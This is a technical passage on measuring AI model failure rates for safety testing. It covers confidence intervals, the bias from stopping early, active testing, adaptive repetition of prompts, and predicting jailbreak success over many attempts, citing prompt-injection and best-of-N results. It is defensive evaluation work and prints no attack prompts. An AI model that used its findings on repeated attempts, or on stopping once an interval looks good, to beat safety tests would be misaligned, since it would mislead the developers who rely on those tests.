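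The usual formula is also unreliable when failures are few, because it treats the count as normally distributed. With 2 failures in 100 queries, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, but a failure rate can't be negative. If the true rate is 2%, a random sample of 100 queries contains no failures about 13% of the time, and the formula then gives 0% with a margin of error of zero. Mostly for this reason, its "95%" intervals contain the true rate only about 87% of the time at this sample size, and about 93% of the time at 500 queries.

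An exact 95% interval is calculated from the binomial distribution. For 10 failures in 500 trials, it runs from 0.96% to 3.65%. At the lower limit, 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval extends further above the observed rate of 2% than below it, which is appropriate for a small count. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. For 2 failures in 100 trials, it runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. The exact interval is the better choice when there are fewer than a few dozen failures, and any statistics package can compute it.

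### Why stopping when the interval looks good breaks it

All of this assumes that the tester chose the sample size beforehand, rather than checking the interval after each query and stopping once it was narrow enough.

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time. A tester checks the usual margin of error from the 200th query onward and stops as soon as it is 1 percentage point or less. That margin depends on the estimated rate, so a run with few failures looks precise early. About 9% of runs stop at the first check, having seen one failure or none, and report a rate of 0.5% or less. Altogether, more than 14% of runs end with an interval wholly below 2%, which makes the model look safer than it is. A proper 95% interval should fall below the true rate in only about 2.5% of runs.

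Other stopping rules also make the interval less reliable, because each look at the data is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With roughly normal data, the chance that at least one of five equally spaced 95% intervals misses is about 14%, rising to 19% with ten looks and 37% with a hundred. A tester who keeps looking forever is certain to see a miss eventually, so someone who wants an interval below some release limit can often get one by waiting.

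A tester who knows in advance how many looks there will be can correct for them with *group sequential testing*, a method from clinical trials. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model evaluation. The method uses a wider interval at every look, so that the chance of any interval missing the true rate stays at 5%. For five looks, the interval is 2.41 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. In the example pool, this raises the final margin modestly, from 1.2 points to 1.5.

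Arviv and colleagues replayed a public leaderboard of 206 vision-language models. A margin of 3 points required about 15% of the test examples, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. Going from 8,000 examples to the full 14,400 narrowed the full width of the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7, partly because the leaderboard weights each dataset equally, so the small, variable datasets limit the precision of the total.

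They also tried dropping any model once its score was confidently below 60 points, which cut the total number of examples from 50% of the benchmark to 30%. A tester could likewise set a release limit on failures and stop once the interval lies entirely on one side of it. But the method assumes normally distributed data, and the first of five looks at the example pool would come after 100 queries and about two failures. So the looks need to start later for rare failures than for an accuracy score.

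### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

A *confidence sequence* removes the need to plan the looks. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{the true rate lies in } C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 95\%.$$

A confidence sequence guarantees coverage for all values of $n$ together, rather than for one at a time as an ordinary interval does, so the tester can check the results after each query and stop for any reason, including that they look good.

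The simplest construction divides the 5% among the queries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which uses such sequences to test explanations of how neural networks work, allows the $n$-th interval an error of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ and sets its half-width to

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first interval may miss the true rate about 3% of the time, the second about 0.8%, and so on, adding up to 5% over an endless run. After 500 queries $b_n$ is 12.9 points, which is too large to be useful for a failure rate near 2%. The margin is this large because the formula has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where results vary most, and doesn't account for how little they vary when failures are rare.

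A betting method gives much better intervals. For each candidate rate $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each query's result at odds that would be fair if $m$ were the true rate. If $m$ is the true rate, the gambler's wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches \$20 is at most one in twenty. The tester rules out every rate whose gambler has reached \$20, so the true rate has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out during the test.

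The gambler may use any strategy that depends only on past results. One option is to bet according to the beta posterior for the failure rate. With a uniform prior, the gambler's wealth against $m$ after $k$ failures in $n$ queries is 1 divided by the density of Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ at $m$. The confidence sequence therefore keeps every rate at which that density is above 0.05.

For 10 failures in 500 independent draws, this confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.45% to 5.3%. The exact interval for a planned sample of 500 was 0.96% to 3.65%, so being allowed to stop at any time makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide. The amount of widening depends on how the sequence is constructed. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, reports upper limits on two measured rates of 6.6% and 7.4% with a fixed sample, and 19.2% and 21.4% with a confidence sequence. The wider limits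 are still the right ones for a test set that will keep growing, because a fixed-sample limit loses its guarantee when someone adds cases and recalculates it.

A better-informed prior can recover some of the lost precision. With a Beta(1,49) prior, which has a mean of 2%, the same data give an interval of 0.7% to 4.4%. If that prior is badly wrong, the interval is wider, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

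### Using the results of earlier models

Developers often have much better information than a single prior, because they have already run older models on the same prompts. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use those results to predict whether a new model will answer each benchmark question correctly. They then use the predictions to choose the next question and to place the bets used to construct their confidence sequences.

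In terms of failures, one of their methods turns each query into an estimate of the whole rate:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i \;+\; \frac{y_x - \hat p_x}{N\,q(x)}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted failure probability of prompt $i$, $x$ is the prompt queried, $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester chose it, and $y_x$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The left-hand term is the average prediction. The right-hand term corrects that average by the prediction's error on $x$, scaled up because one prompt represents the whole pool. If the predictions are one percentage point too low on average, the corrections average one point and cancel the error. More accurate predictions make the corrections smaller and the interval narrower. If the predictions are poor, the tester needs more queries, but the result is still valid.

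Hsu and Shekhar tested this on simulated models answering 500 questions. Four of the five kinds of simulated model came from a statistical fit to real benchmark records. Some kinds resembled the earlier models less than others, and for these the intervals shrank more slowly. No rule for choosing questions was best in every case, but random choice combined with betting was competitive in all five.

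With the betting method, a rule designed to shrink the interval quickly did much worse than choosing questions at random, even when the program had the true probabilities. The rule gave some questions a very small chance of selection, and a result from one of those questions would produce a huge correction. The gambler has to make small bets to avoid being ruined by such a correction, so the evidence builds up slowly.

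The practical tests used only 16 runs for each kind of model, and the program checked a grid of candidate rates rather than all of them. Hsu and Shekhar call the grid version a heuristic and warn that it does not guarantee 95% coverage in general. So past results seem useful for narrowing an interval, but the case for choosing questions in an elaborate way is still weak.

### Active testing

*Active testing* deliberately samples prompts unevenly and weights the results to correct for it. The tester gives every prompt in the pool a known, non-zero probability of being the next query, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities can change after every query.

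The usual weights come from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Their *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,y_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + (r_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}, \qquad r_m = \frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m}.$$

$N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of queries, $y_m$ is 1 if the model failed on the $m$-th query and 0 if it passed, and $q_m$ is the probability the tester assigned to the $m$-th prompt just before drawing it.

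Before the $m$-th draw, $N-m+1$ prompts remain, so $r_m$ is the chance the drawn prompt would have had in an equal draw, $1/(N-m+1)$, divided by its actual chance. If the tester made the prompt three times as likely as an equal draw would, $r_m$ is 1/3 and the weight falls below 1; if the tester made it less likely, the weight rises above 1. The factor $(N-M)/(N-m)$ scales this correction according to the query's position. It is zero if the tester runs the whole pool, because there is then nothing to correct. If all remaining prompts are equally likely at every draw, every weight is 1 and LURE is the ordinary proportion of failures among the prompts tested.

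Before each draw, the tester knows how many of the prompts tested so far have failed. The next result, divided by the probability $q_m$ of drawing that prompt, equals on average the number of failures among the remaining prompts. Adding the two numbers and dividing by $N$ gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. A plain average of the $M$ estimates, one from each draw, would also be unbiased, but it gives early queries more weight than late ones. Farquhar and colleagues combine the estimates so that the expected weight is 1 at every position, which usually reduces the variance.

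For example, in a pool of four prompts, A fails and B, C and D pass, so the true failure rate is 25%. The tester can run only two queries and suspects A, so they give A a 1/2 chance of being drawn first and the others 1/6 each. For the second draw, the tester rescales the chances of the remaining three prompts to add up to 1. If B was drawn first, A's chance becomes $\frac{1/2}{5/6} = 0.6$.

If A comes first, $r_1 = \frac{1/4}{1/2} = \frac{1}{2}$, so its weight is $1 + \left(\frac{1}{2} - 1\right) \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$, and the estimate is half of that. If A comes second, its weight is $r_2 = \frac{1/3}{0.6} \approx 0.56$.

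| Outcome | Probability | LURE estimate | Unweighted hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A comes first | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |
| A comes second | 30% | 27.8% | 50% |
| A is not among the two | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 25% | 40% |

LURE is right on average, while the unweighted hit rate overstates the failure rate because the tester favored A. LURE is also more precise than two equally likely draws, with a standard deviation of 13 points compared with 25. But if the tester had wrongly suspected B and given B the chance of 1/2, the standard deviation would be 32 points. The estimate would still average 25%, but a poor guess about where the failures are can make it less precise than equally likely draws.

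Every prompt that might fail needs some chance of selection. If a tester draws only from the cluster in the example pool, weighting can't correct for the 40 failures outside it, and the estimate averages 1.6% instead of 2%. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adapting a rule that always picks the top-rated prompt so that, with a small probability, it picks at random from all the remaining prompts instead. This makes the estimate unbiased, but a small probability of random picks produces large weights and therefore a wide margin of error.

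### The best sampling for estimation also favours failures

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ideal is to sample each prompt in proportion to its true loss, which for a pass/fail verdict means sampling only failures. If a tester could draw only from the 200 failing prompts in the example pool, each with a chance of 1/200, the first query would fail and have a weight of $\frac{200}{10{,}000} = 0.02$, so the estimate would be exactly 2% after one query. This is impossible in practice, because setting the chance to 1/200 requires already knowing how many prompts fail, but it shows why a query that will certainly pass contributes so little.

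A real tester has only predicted probabilities of failure. For pass/fail results, sampling in proportion to those probabilities is no better than choosing at random. Sampling in proportion to their square roots is better. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule. The table compares all three methods on the example pool, assuming that the tester knows the failure rates inside and outside the cluster (32% and 0.42%) and makes 500 draws with replacement.

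| Chance of selection | Queries in the cluster | Weight of a failure in the cluster | Weight of a failure elsewhere | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| Proportional to failure probability | 80% | 0.06 | 4.75 | 1.2 points |
| Proportional to its square root | 31% | 0.16 | 1.39 | 0.8 points |

The square-root rule makes a prompt in the cluster about nine times as likely to be drawn as one outside it. Most queries still go outside the cluster, because it has 19 times fewer prompts than the rest of the space. This agrees with the earlier surveying example, where the next query was more useful outside the cluster.

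The 1.2 points in the middle row correctly describe the spread over many runs, but a tester with only one run would usually see a much smaller margin. About two-thirds of these runs find no failure outside the cluster. They give an estimate near 1.6% with a very small apparent margin, because all the failures they find have the same tiny weight. The remaining runs find one or more scattered failures, each of which adds almost a full point to the estimate.

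A search and an active test can send many of the same prompts. In an active test, every prompt has a known chance of being selected, and the tester uses that chance to weight the result. A search that always picks the prompt with the highest expected improvement has no such chances to use for weighting, and the tester cannot add them afterwards.

### What active testing has achieved on language models

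Most research on active testing tries to save labels because it assumes that human grading is expensive and the model's outputs are cheap. Some methods therefore run the target model on the whole pool of test inputs before choosing which outputs to grade. These methods would not help a tester limited to 500 queries, who needs to save queries more than labels.

Kossen and colleagues worked with image classifiers and needed only a quarter to a half as many labels as random sampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification. It replaced the repeatedly retrained surrogate with a fixed language model that was given a few labelled examples in its prompt. Over budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. Random sampling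 would need nearly 50% more labels to match that.

A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target model ten times its size. Berrada and colleagues also tested using the surrogate's uncertainty to choose the examples, without running the target model beforehand, and this still worked well. That version would suit evaluations with a limited number of queries.

The main failure in the active testing experiments came from bad labels. On one set of film reviews, active testing with the larger surrogate did poorly, and 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss turned out to be mislabelled. Removing the high-loss examples solved the problem. A red team should expect the same problem with an unreliable judge, because a method that samples likely failures will also sample many of the judge's false alarms.

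These experiments measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct label, which varies more smoothly than a pass/fail verdict on written answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE to written answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* and found that it did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to LURE's weighting, which gives a large weight to a question that the surrogate is confident about but the target gets wrong, so that one result can dominate the estimate.

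Their alternative divides the pool into five groups and samples at random within each. To form the groups, a smaller model answers every question ten times. Questions whose answers all agree in meaning form one group, and the rest are split into four equal groups by how much their answers differ. *Neyman allocation*, a classical rule, sets each group's share of the queries in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Liu and colleagues estimate that standard deviation from the smaller model's consistency and add a constant of 0.75 so that no group gets too few queries. The final estimate weights each group's average by the group's size.

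With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. It matched the precision of random sampling with 15 to 28% fewer labels, depending on the benchmark (144 instead of 200 on one), and 22.9% fewer on average. The gain is modest partly because the constant keeps the sampling nearly even, so no group can receive more than 1.67 times as many queries per prompt as another. For a rare failure concentrated in one cluster, the ideal ratio may be much larger, but a larger ratio also makes the estimate worse if the smaller model is wrong about where the cluster is.

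Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep LURE and reduce its variance with cheap predictions. In a red team, these could be a fast classifier's verdicts on outputs that people will grade later. If $\tilde y_i$ is the classifier's verdict on prompt $i$ and $\tilde R$ is its average over the pool, the method replaces each human verdict $y_i$ in the LURE formula with

$$y_i - \lambda\,(\tilde y_i - \tilde R).$$

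The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the classifier is poor. If the estimate and its correction have a correlation of 0.8, the best $\lambda$ cuts the variance by 64% and the margin by 40%. A poorly chosen $\lambda$ can increase the variance, and the paper suggests 0.5 as a cautious choice. The classifier needs an output for every prompt in the pool, so this version reduces human grading but not the number of queries.

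The method nearly always had a lower median error than LURE or random sampling in 1,000 trials on each of several tabular and image datasets, with up to 500 labels. Random sampling beat plain LURE on the image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly there. None of the tests involved language models.

Margins of error for weighted estimates are also less reliable than those for a random sample. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues give intervals that become accurate as the number of labels grows, but these are not guaranteed to be accurate for a small sample. Berrada and colleagues estimate the size of the error by resampling the weighted results, a method that worked in most of their runs but has no mathematical proof. With few failures and uneven weights, both methods can miss a group of failures that the sample did not include.

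*CELEUS* addresses this by combining weighted sampling with betting, so its intervals are valid for any sample size and at any stopping time. It reached its target precision with 54 to 62% fewer graded examples than the methods it was compared with. It too runs the target model on the whole pool first, so a tester with few queries would need a version that relies on a surrogate's predictions alone. Until someone has tested such a version on rare failures, a plain random sample with an exact interval is the safer choice for a budget of 500 queries.

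## Spending queries where a model's behaviour is most uncertain

A random sample suits a large population of prompts, where the tester runs each chosen prompt once. Some safety tests instead use a small fixed set, such as 100 harmful requests that a model should always refuse. The tester can then run every prompt several times and must decide which to repeat. Kher and colleagues pick the prompt whose next run should most reduce uncertainty about the whole set, whether or not that run fails. This makes their method the closest counterpart to Bayesian red teaming among estimation methods. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) had already applied a similar idea to classifiers.

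### Three summaries of one set of prompts

Each prompt has its own beta posterior, updated by the rule given earlier. Let $\theta_m$ be the failure probability of the $m$-th of $M$ prompts. The tester can summarize the set in at least three ways:

- the average, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \theta_m$
- the number of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold $\nu$
- the failure probability of the worst prompt, $\max_m \theta_m$

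Kher and colleagues count passes instead of failures, so their worst prompt is the one with the lowest pass rate, but the arithmetic is the same. The average failure rate and the worst prompt's failure rate can differ a great deal. If every prompt in a set of 100 fails 2% of the time, both rates are 2%. If two prompts always fail and the rest never do, the average is still 2%, but the worst prompt's rate is 100%.

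The threshold count has a simple posterior. Let $g_m$ be the posterior probability that $\theta_m$ exceeds $\nu$. If the prompts are independent, the count has mean $\sum_m g_m$ and variance $\sum_m g_m(1-g_m)$. The other two summaries require simulation. The program draws a value from each prompt's posterior, computes the summary and repeats this 10,000 times, which takes less than a second for 100 prompts and uses no queries.

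The worst prompt's failure rate is the summary most sensitive to the prior. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 prompts ten times and sees no failures. With uniform priors, the posterior gives an even chance that the worst prompt fails more than 36% of the time. With the Beta(1,49) prior used earlier, that figure drops to 8%.

### Which prompt to run next

Kher and colleagues aim their queries at the threshold count. The value of a query is the amount by which it should reduce the variance of the count, which makes this a version of the surveying utility for prompts with random results. Running prompt $m$ changes only that prompt's term, so the expected reduction is

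$$g_m(1-g_m) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[g_{m,z}(1-g_{m,z})\big],$$

where $z$ is the result of the next run and $g_{m,z}$ is the updated probability.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two prompts, P and Q, start with uniform priors. The model has failed on P 9 times in 10 and on Q 2 times in 4.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior | Beta(10,2) | Beta(3,3) |
| Chance that the next run fails | 83% | 50% |
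| Chance that the failure probability exceeds 0.5 | 99.4% | 50% |
| Variance now | 0.00583 | 0.250 |
| Expected variance after one more run | 0.00579 | 0.226 |
| Expected reduction | 0.00004 | 0.024 |

Another failure on Q would raise the chance that it belongs above the threshold to 66%, and a pass would lower it to 34%. Either way, the remaining variance is $0.66 \times 0.34$, or about 0.226. P almost certainly belongs above the threshold, and one more run is unlikely to change that. A search that may repeat prompts would return to P because P is more likely to fail. The estimator queries Q because that is nearly 700 times as useful for its purpose.

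The expected reduction depends on how likely the next run is to fail, which the tester doesn't know exactly. The *greedy* version of the algorithm estimates this probability with the posterior mean, while the other draws a value by Thompson sampling. Both choose Q here, because even if Thompson sampling drew a failure probability of 1 for P, the expected reduction would be only 0.003. In the experiments, the greedy version was usually slightly more efficient.

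For estimating the average, Q is still the better choice, but it is only about six times as useful as P. The best prompts to repeat are those that fail about half the time, because their results vary most from run to run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, run every task a few times, estimate how variable each one is, and divide the remaining runs by Neyman allocation, which gives more runs to more variable tasks. A task that fails half the time should get about five times as many runs as one that fails 1% of the time. They fix the number of initial runs and the weight of those results in advance, which keeps the combined estimate unbiased.

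With 8 to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance by 12.8 to 33.6% on average compared with running every task equally often, across 107 combinations of model and benchmark. Even a 33.6% reduction shrinks the margin of error by less than a fifth. A tester who already knew the failure probabilities would have cut the variance by about 60%, but much of that gain is lost because the tester has to learn where the variation is.

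### Savings on four benchmarks

Kher and colleagues compared their algorithm with equal repetition, which cycles through the prompts in order. They collected many runs of each prompt in advance, then replayed the selection 1,000 times. The table shows how many queries the greedy version of their algorithm needed to match the accuracy that equal repetition reached with its full budget.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Prompts | Pass-rate threshold | Equal repetition | Greedy (approximate) |
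| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | GPT-5.4 nano answers questions using web search | 27 | 0.9 | 405 | 240 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 mini does household tasks in a text simulation | 15 | 0.9 | 225 | 120 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o mini competes with GPT-4.1 nano for a judge's preference | 80 | 0.75 | 4,000 | 2,080 |
| JailbreakBench | GPT-4o mini should refuse harmful requests | 100 | 0.95 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

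The average saving on the two agentic benchmarks, GAIA and ALFWorld, was 43 to 44%. Kher and colleagues report a saving of more than 50% on MT-Bench, but their breakdown gives 48% for the threshold in the table.

These gains depend on how accuracy is measured. The main comparison measures each estimate against the posterior from all the stored runs. After an average of ten runs per prompt, equal repetition had 3.4 times the error of the greedy version on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When the estimates were instead measured against a plain count of the prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios were only 1.11 and 1.02. On MT-Bench the ratio was about 1.4 by either measure.

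The agentic benchmarks had only 20 stored runs per prompt, too few to settle whether a pass rate is above 0.9, so neither reference can be treated as the truth. The savings there show how quickly a tester can match the result of running every prompt 20 times, and are weaker evidence of how quickly a tester can reach the right answer.

The algorithm saved no queries on JailbreakBench because GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the requests nearly every time and the threshold was very high, at 0.95. With a uniform prior, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before the tester can be 95% sure that its refusal rate exceeds 0.95. Almost every prompt therefore needed more runs, and the algorithm gained little by choosing one over another. With a threshold of 0.8, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the algorithm could move on to the few uncertain prompts. It saved 54 to 84% of queries at thresholds of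 0.8 or lower.

This negative result matters for safety testing, where developers often want nearly every harmful request to have a very low failure probability. Adaptive repetition helps most when prompts differ clearly and the threshold falls between them. Across all the thresholds Kher and colleagues tried on the four benchmarks, the greedy version had the lower error in 22 of 25 cases after an average of ten runs per prompt.

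The summaries were often more informative than the savings. On MT-Bench, one model reliably won on 23 prompts and the other on about 20, differences hidden by the overall average, in which the judge preferred each model about half the time. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% posterior probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a request would succeed on almost every attempt, even if the model's average refusal rate was high.

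Kher and colleagues also argue that a single run overstates reliability. On GAIA, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one run, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6. Much of this gap comes from comparing different quantities, since the agent will usually answer a question with a pass rate of 0.6 correctly in a single run. It is fairer to compare the averages, which were 63% in the single run and 54% in the posterior. But the single run used temperature 0 and the repeated runs used temperature 1, so these averages are for slightly different target models.

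A developer can use the same approach to compare a model before and after a repair. For each prompt, the program adds the expected variance reductions for the two versions. It then runs both versions on the prompt with the largest total, so each version gets the same number of runs on every prompt. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 queries per version, this identified the better version 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal repetition. Choosing prompts separately for each version raised this to 92%, but part of any estimated difference may then come from the different selection of prompts.

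### Prompts outside the set

The posterior describes only the randomness of the model's results on the prompts in the set. A tester who knew the model's exact failure probability on every JailbreakBench prompt would have a posterior variance of zero, but would still not know how the model responds to other harmful requests. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) computes a posterior mean and variance for a benchmark's average from a fixed number of runs, so its estimate also covers only the benchmark's own questions.

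Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this distinction matters. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each. If $N$ is the number of problems and $R$ the number of runs of each, the variance of a model's score as an estimate for new problems of the same kind is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

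where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the pass rate between problems and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of one problem. More runs shrink only the second term. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so the first term was much larger.

Even repeating each problem without limit would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent produced an interval about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the 99 problems tested. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

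### Whether choosing prompts adaptively distorts the posterior

Kher and colleagues state that their posterior remains valid even though earlier results determine which prompts get more runs. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ stand for all the failure probabilities and $\pi(\theta)$ for the prior. If the $j$-th query ran prompt $x_j$ and gave result $y_j$, then

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_j s(x_j \mid \text{past results})\; p(y_j \mid x_j, \theta).$$

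The factor $s$ is the probability that the selection rule chose $x_j$. It depends on past results but not on $\theta$, so it cancels when the tester rescales the posterior. The tester can therefore ignore how the program chose the prompts. This also applies to a search for failures, as long as the record includes every query.

The argument assumes that the prior and the statistical model are right. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If each prompt's failure probability were drawn from the prior, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. This 95% is an average over the prior, and the share of intervals that contain the true value can be much lower for any particular target model.

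In the example pool, a poor prior can make the estimated failure rate badly wrong. Suppose a tester gives every prompt an independent uniform prior, runs 500 random prompts once each and sees 10 failures. The 9,500 untested prompts keep their prior mean of 50%, while the mean becomes 33% for each prompt that passed and 67% for each that failed. The posterior estimate of the pool's failure rate is then 49.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, although the true rate is 2%. Choosing a different 500 prompts would hardly change this estimate.

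Kher and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the greedy version had run every prompt in their small sets at least once after an average of four queries per prompt. With a larger pool, the program needs to learn a prior from all the results together. Shen and colleagues do this by treating the tasks' pass probabilities as draws from a beta distribution with unknown shape, so results on some tasks inform the estimates for others.

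Statisticians have had a similar argument about stopping a test early. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, studied Bayesian comparisons of hypotheses in which the researcher looks at the data before deciding whether to continue. They conclude that only researchers whose priors adequately represent their beliefs can fully rely on the claim that stopping doesn't matter. In practice, many priors are defaults chosen for convenience, including the uniform prior in the example above.

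More data usually makes the prior matter less, but this does not fully solve the problem. Du, Nair and Janson (2025) proved in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* that, under mild conditions, the credible interval from adaptive data approaches the usual large-sample interval for any reasonable prior. But the usual interval can itself be wrong for adaptive data, as it is when batched Thompson sampling chooses between two equally good options. The credible interval is then also wrong, even after the prior has stopped mattering. The prior's influence may also fade very slowly, because a good bandit algorithm rarely returns to an option that looks bad. A confidence sequence does not depend on the prior, but it gives a wider interval.

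Kher and colleagues report coverage for a separate experiment in which they knew the true answer. Two language models acted as judges and rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted to count the responses that a judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. With a flexible statistical model that gave each rating its own probability, the 90% credible intervals from adaptive selection contained the true count in 98 to 100% of runs. With equal repetition, the intervals for one of the judges contained it in 78% of runs.

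They then tried a second statistical model, which assumed that each judge's ratings for a response cluster around one level, but one judge often split its ratings between the two ends of the scale. Coverage for that judge fell to between 13 and 23%, because the adaptive rule concentrated its queries on the responses that the statistical model described worst. A tester should therefore check the fit on the prompts that receive the most runs.

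### The chance of at least one failure in many attempts

An attacker can try the same prompt many times. If the model fails on a prompt with probability $\theta$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-\theta)^N$. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. For a set of prompts, the tester must apply this formula to each prompt and then average the results, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does. Applying it to the average failure rate gives the wrong answer when failure rates differ between prompts. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one failure in three invented sets, all with an average failure rate of 1%.

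| Failures in the set | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Half fail 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| One in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Real models also depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would be 99%.

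Measuring the risk of 1,000 attempts directly takes 1,000 queries per prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead predict it from fewer attempts with a method called SABER. They make $n$ attempts at each harmful request, count the successes and fit a beta distribution, Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$, to the success probabilities across requests. For large $N$, the share of requests that survive every attempt is then roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $S_n$ is the share that survived the first $n$ attempts, the prediction is

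$$S_N \approx S_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.37. After 1,000 attempts, about $0.25 \times 0.1^{0.37} = 11\%$ should survive, so the attacker succeeds on 89%. A larger $\alpha$ means that the surviving share falls faster. (One remark in the paper has this reversed, but the formula is clear.)

A request with no successes in 100 attempts may still succeed later. If its success probability is 0.3%, it has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance of producing none in 1,000. A simple estimate based on the 100 attempts would put the success probability at zero and predict that the request will never succeed. The beta distribution improves on this estimate by using information from the other requests. With the values that Feng and colleagues fitted in one case ($\alpha = 0.37$,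 $\beta = 2.14$), a request with no successes in 100 attempts has about a 59% chance of at least one success in 1,000 new ones. A uniform prior would put that chance at 91%, so the choice of distribution has a large effect.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They ran each request 10,000 times to establish the true rates. When SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000 attempts, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate. This takes 15,900 queries in total. With about 800, the average error was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

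The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than an attack from a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A developer who ranked the two attacks by average success rate would have put the trained model's first, even though random changes were the greater threat over many attempts.

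The predictions depend on the beta distribution having the right shape. It passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. Cases that fitted poorly tended to have too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. The basic method also implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which some requests never succeed, so the risk levels off below 100%.

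Testing more requests can't confirm the shape of the distribution of success probabilities. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that $n$ runs per prompt determine only the distribution's first $n$ moments, even with unlimited prompts. The first moment is the average, and the second adds information about the spread. With one run per prompt, the three invented sets above would be indistinguishable, although their risks over 100 attempts range from 1% to 63%. With 100 runs per prompt, far fewer distributions fit the data, but a prediction for 1,000 attempts still relies on an assumption about the shape. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

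Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time, it will flag at least one output in 100 attempts for about 63% of prompts, even if the model never fails. A tester who reports this kind of risk should have people check the flagged outputs, especially for prompts with only one apparent failure.

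## What a search result does and does not say about the failure rate

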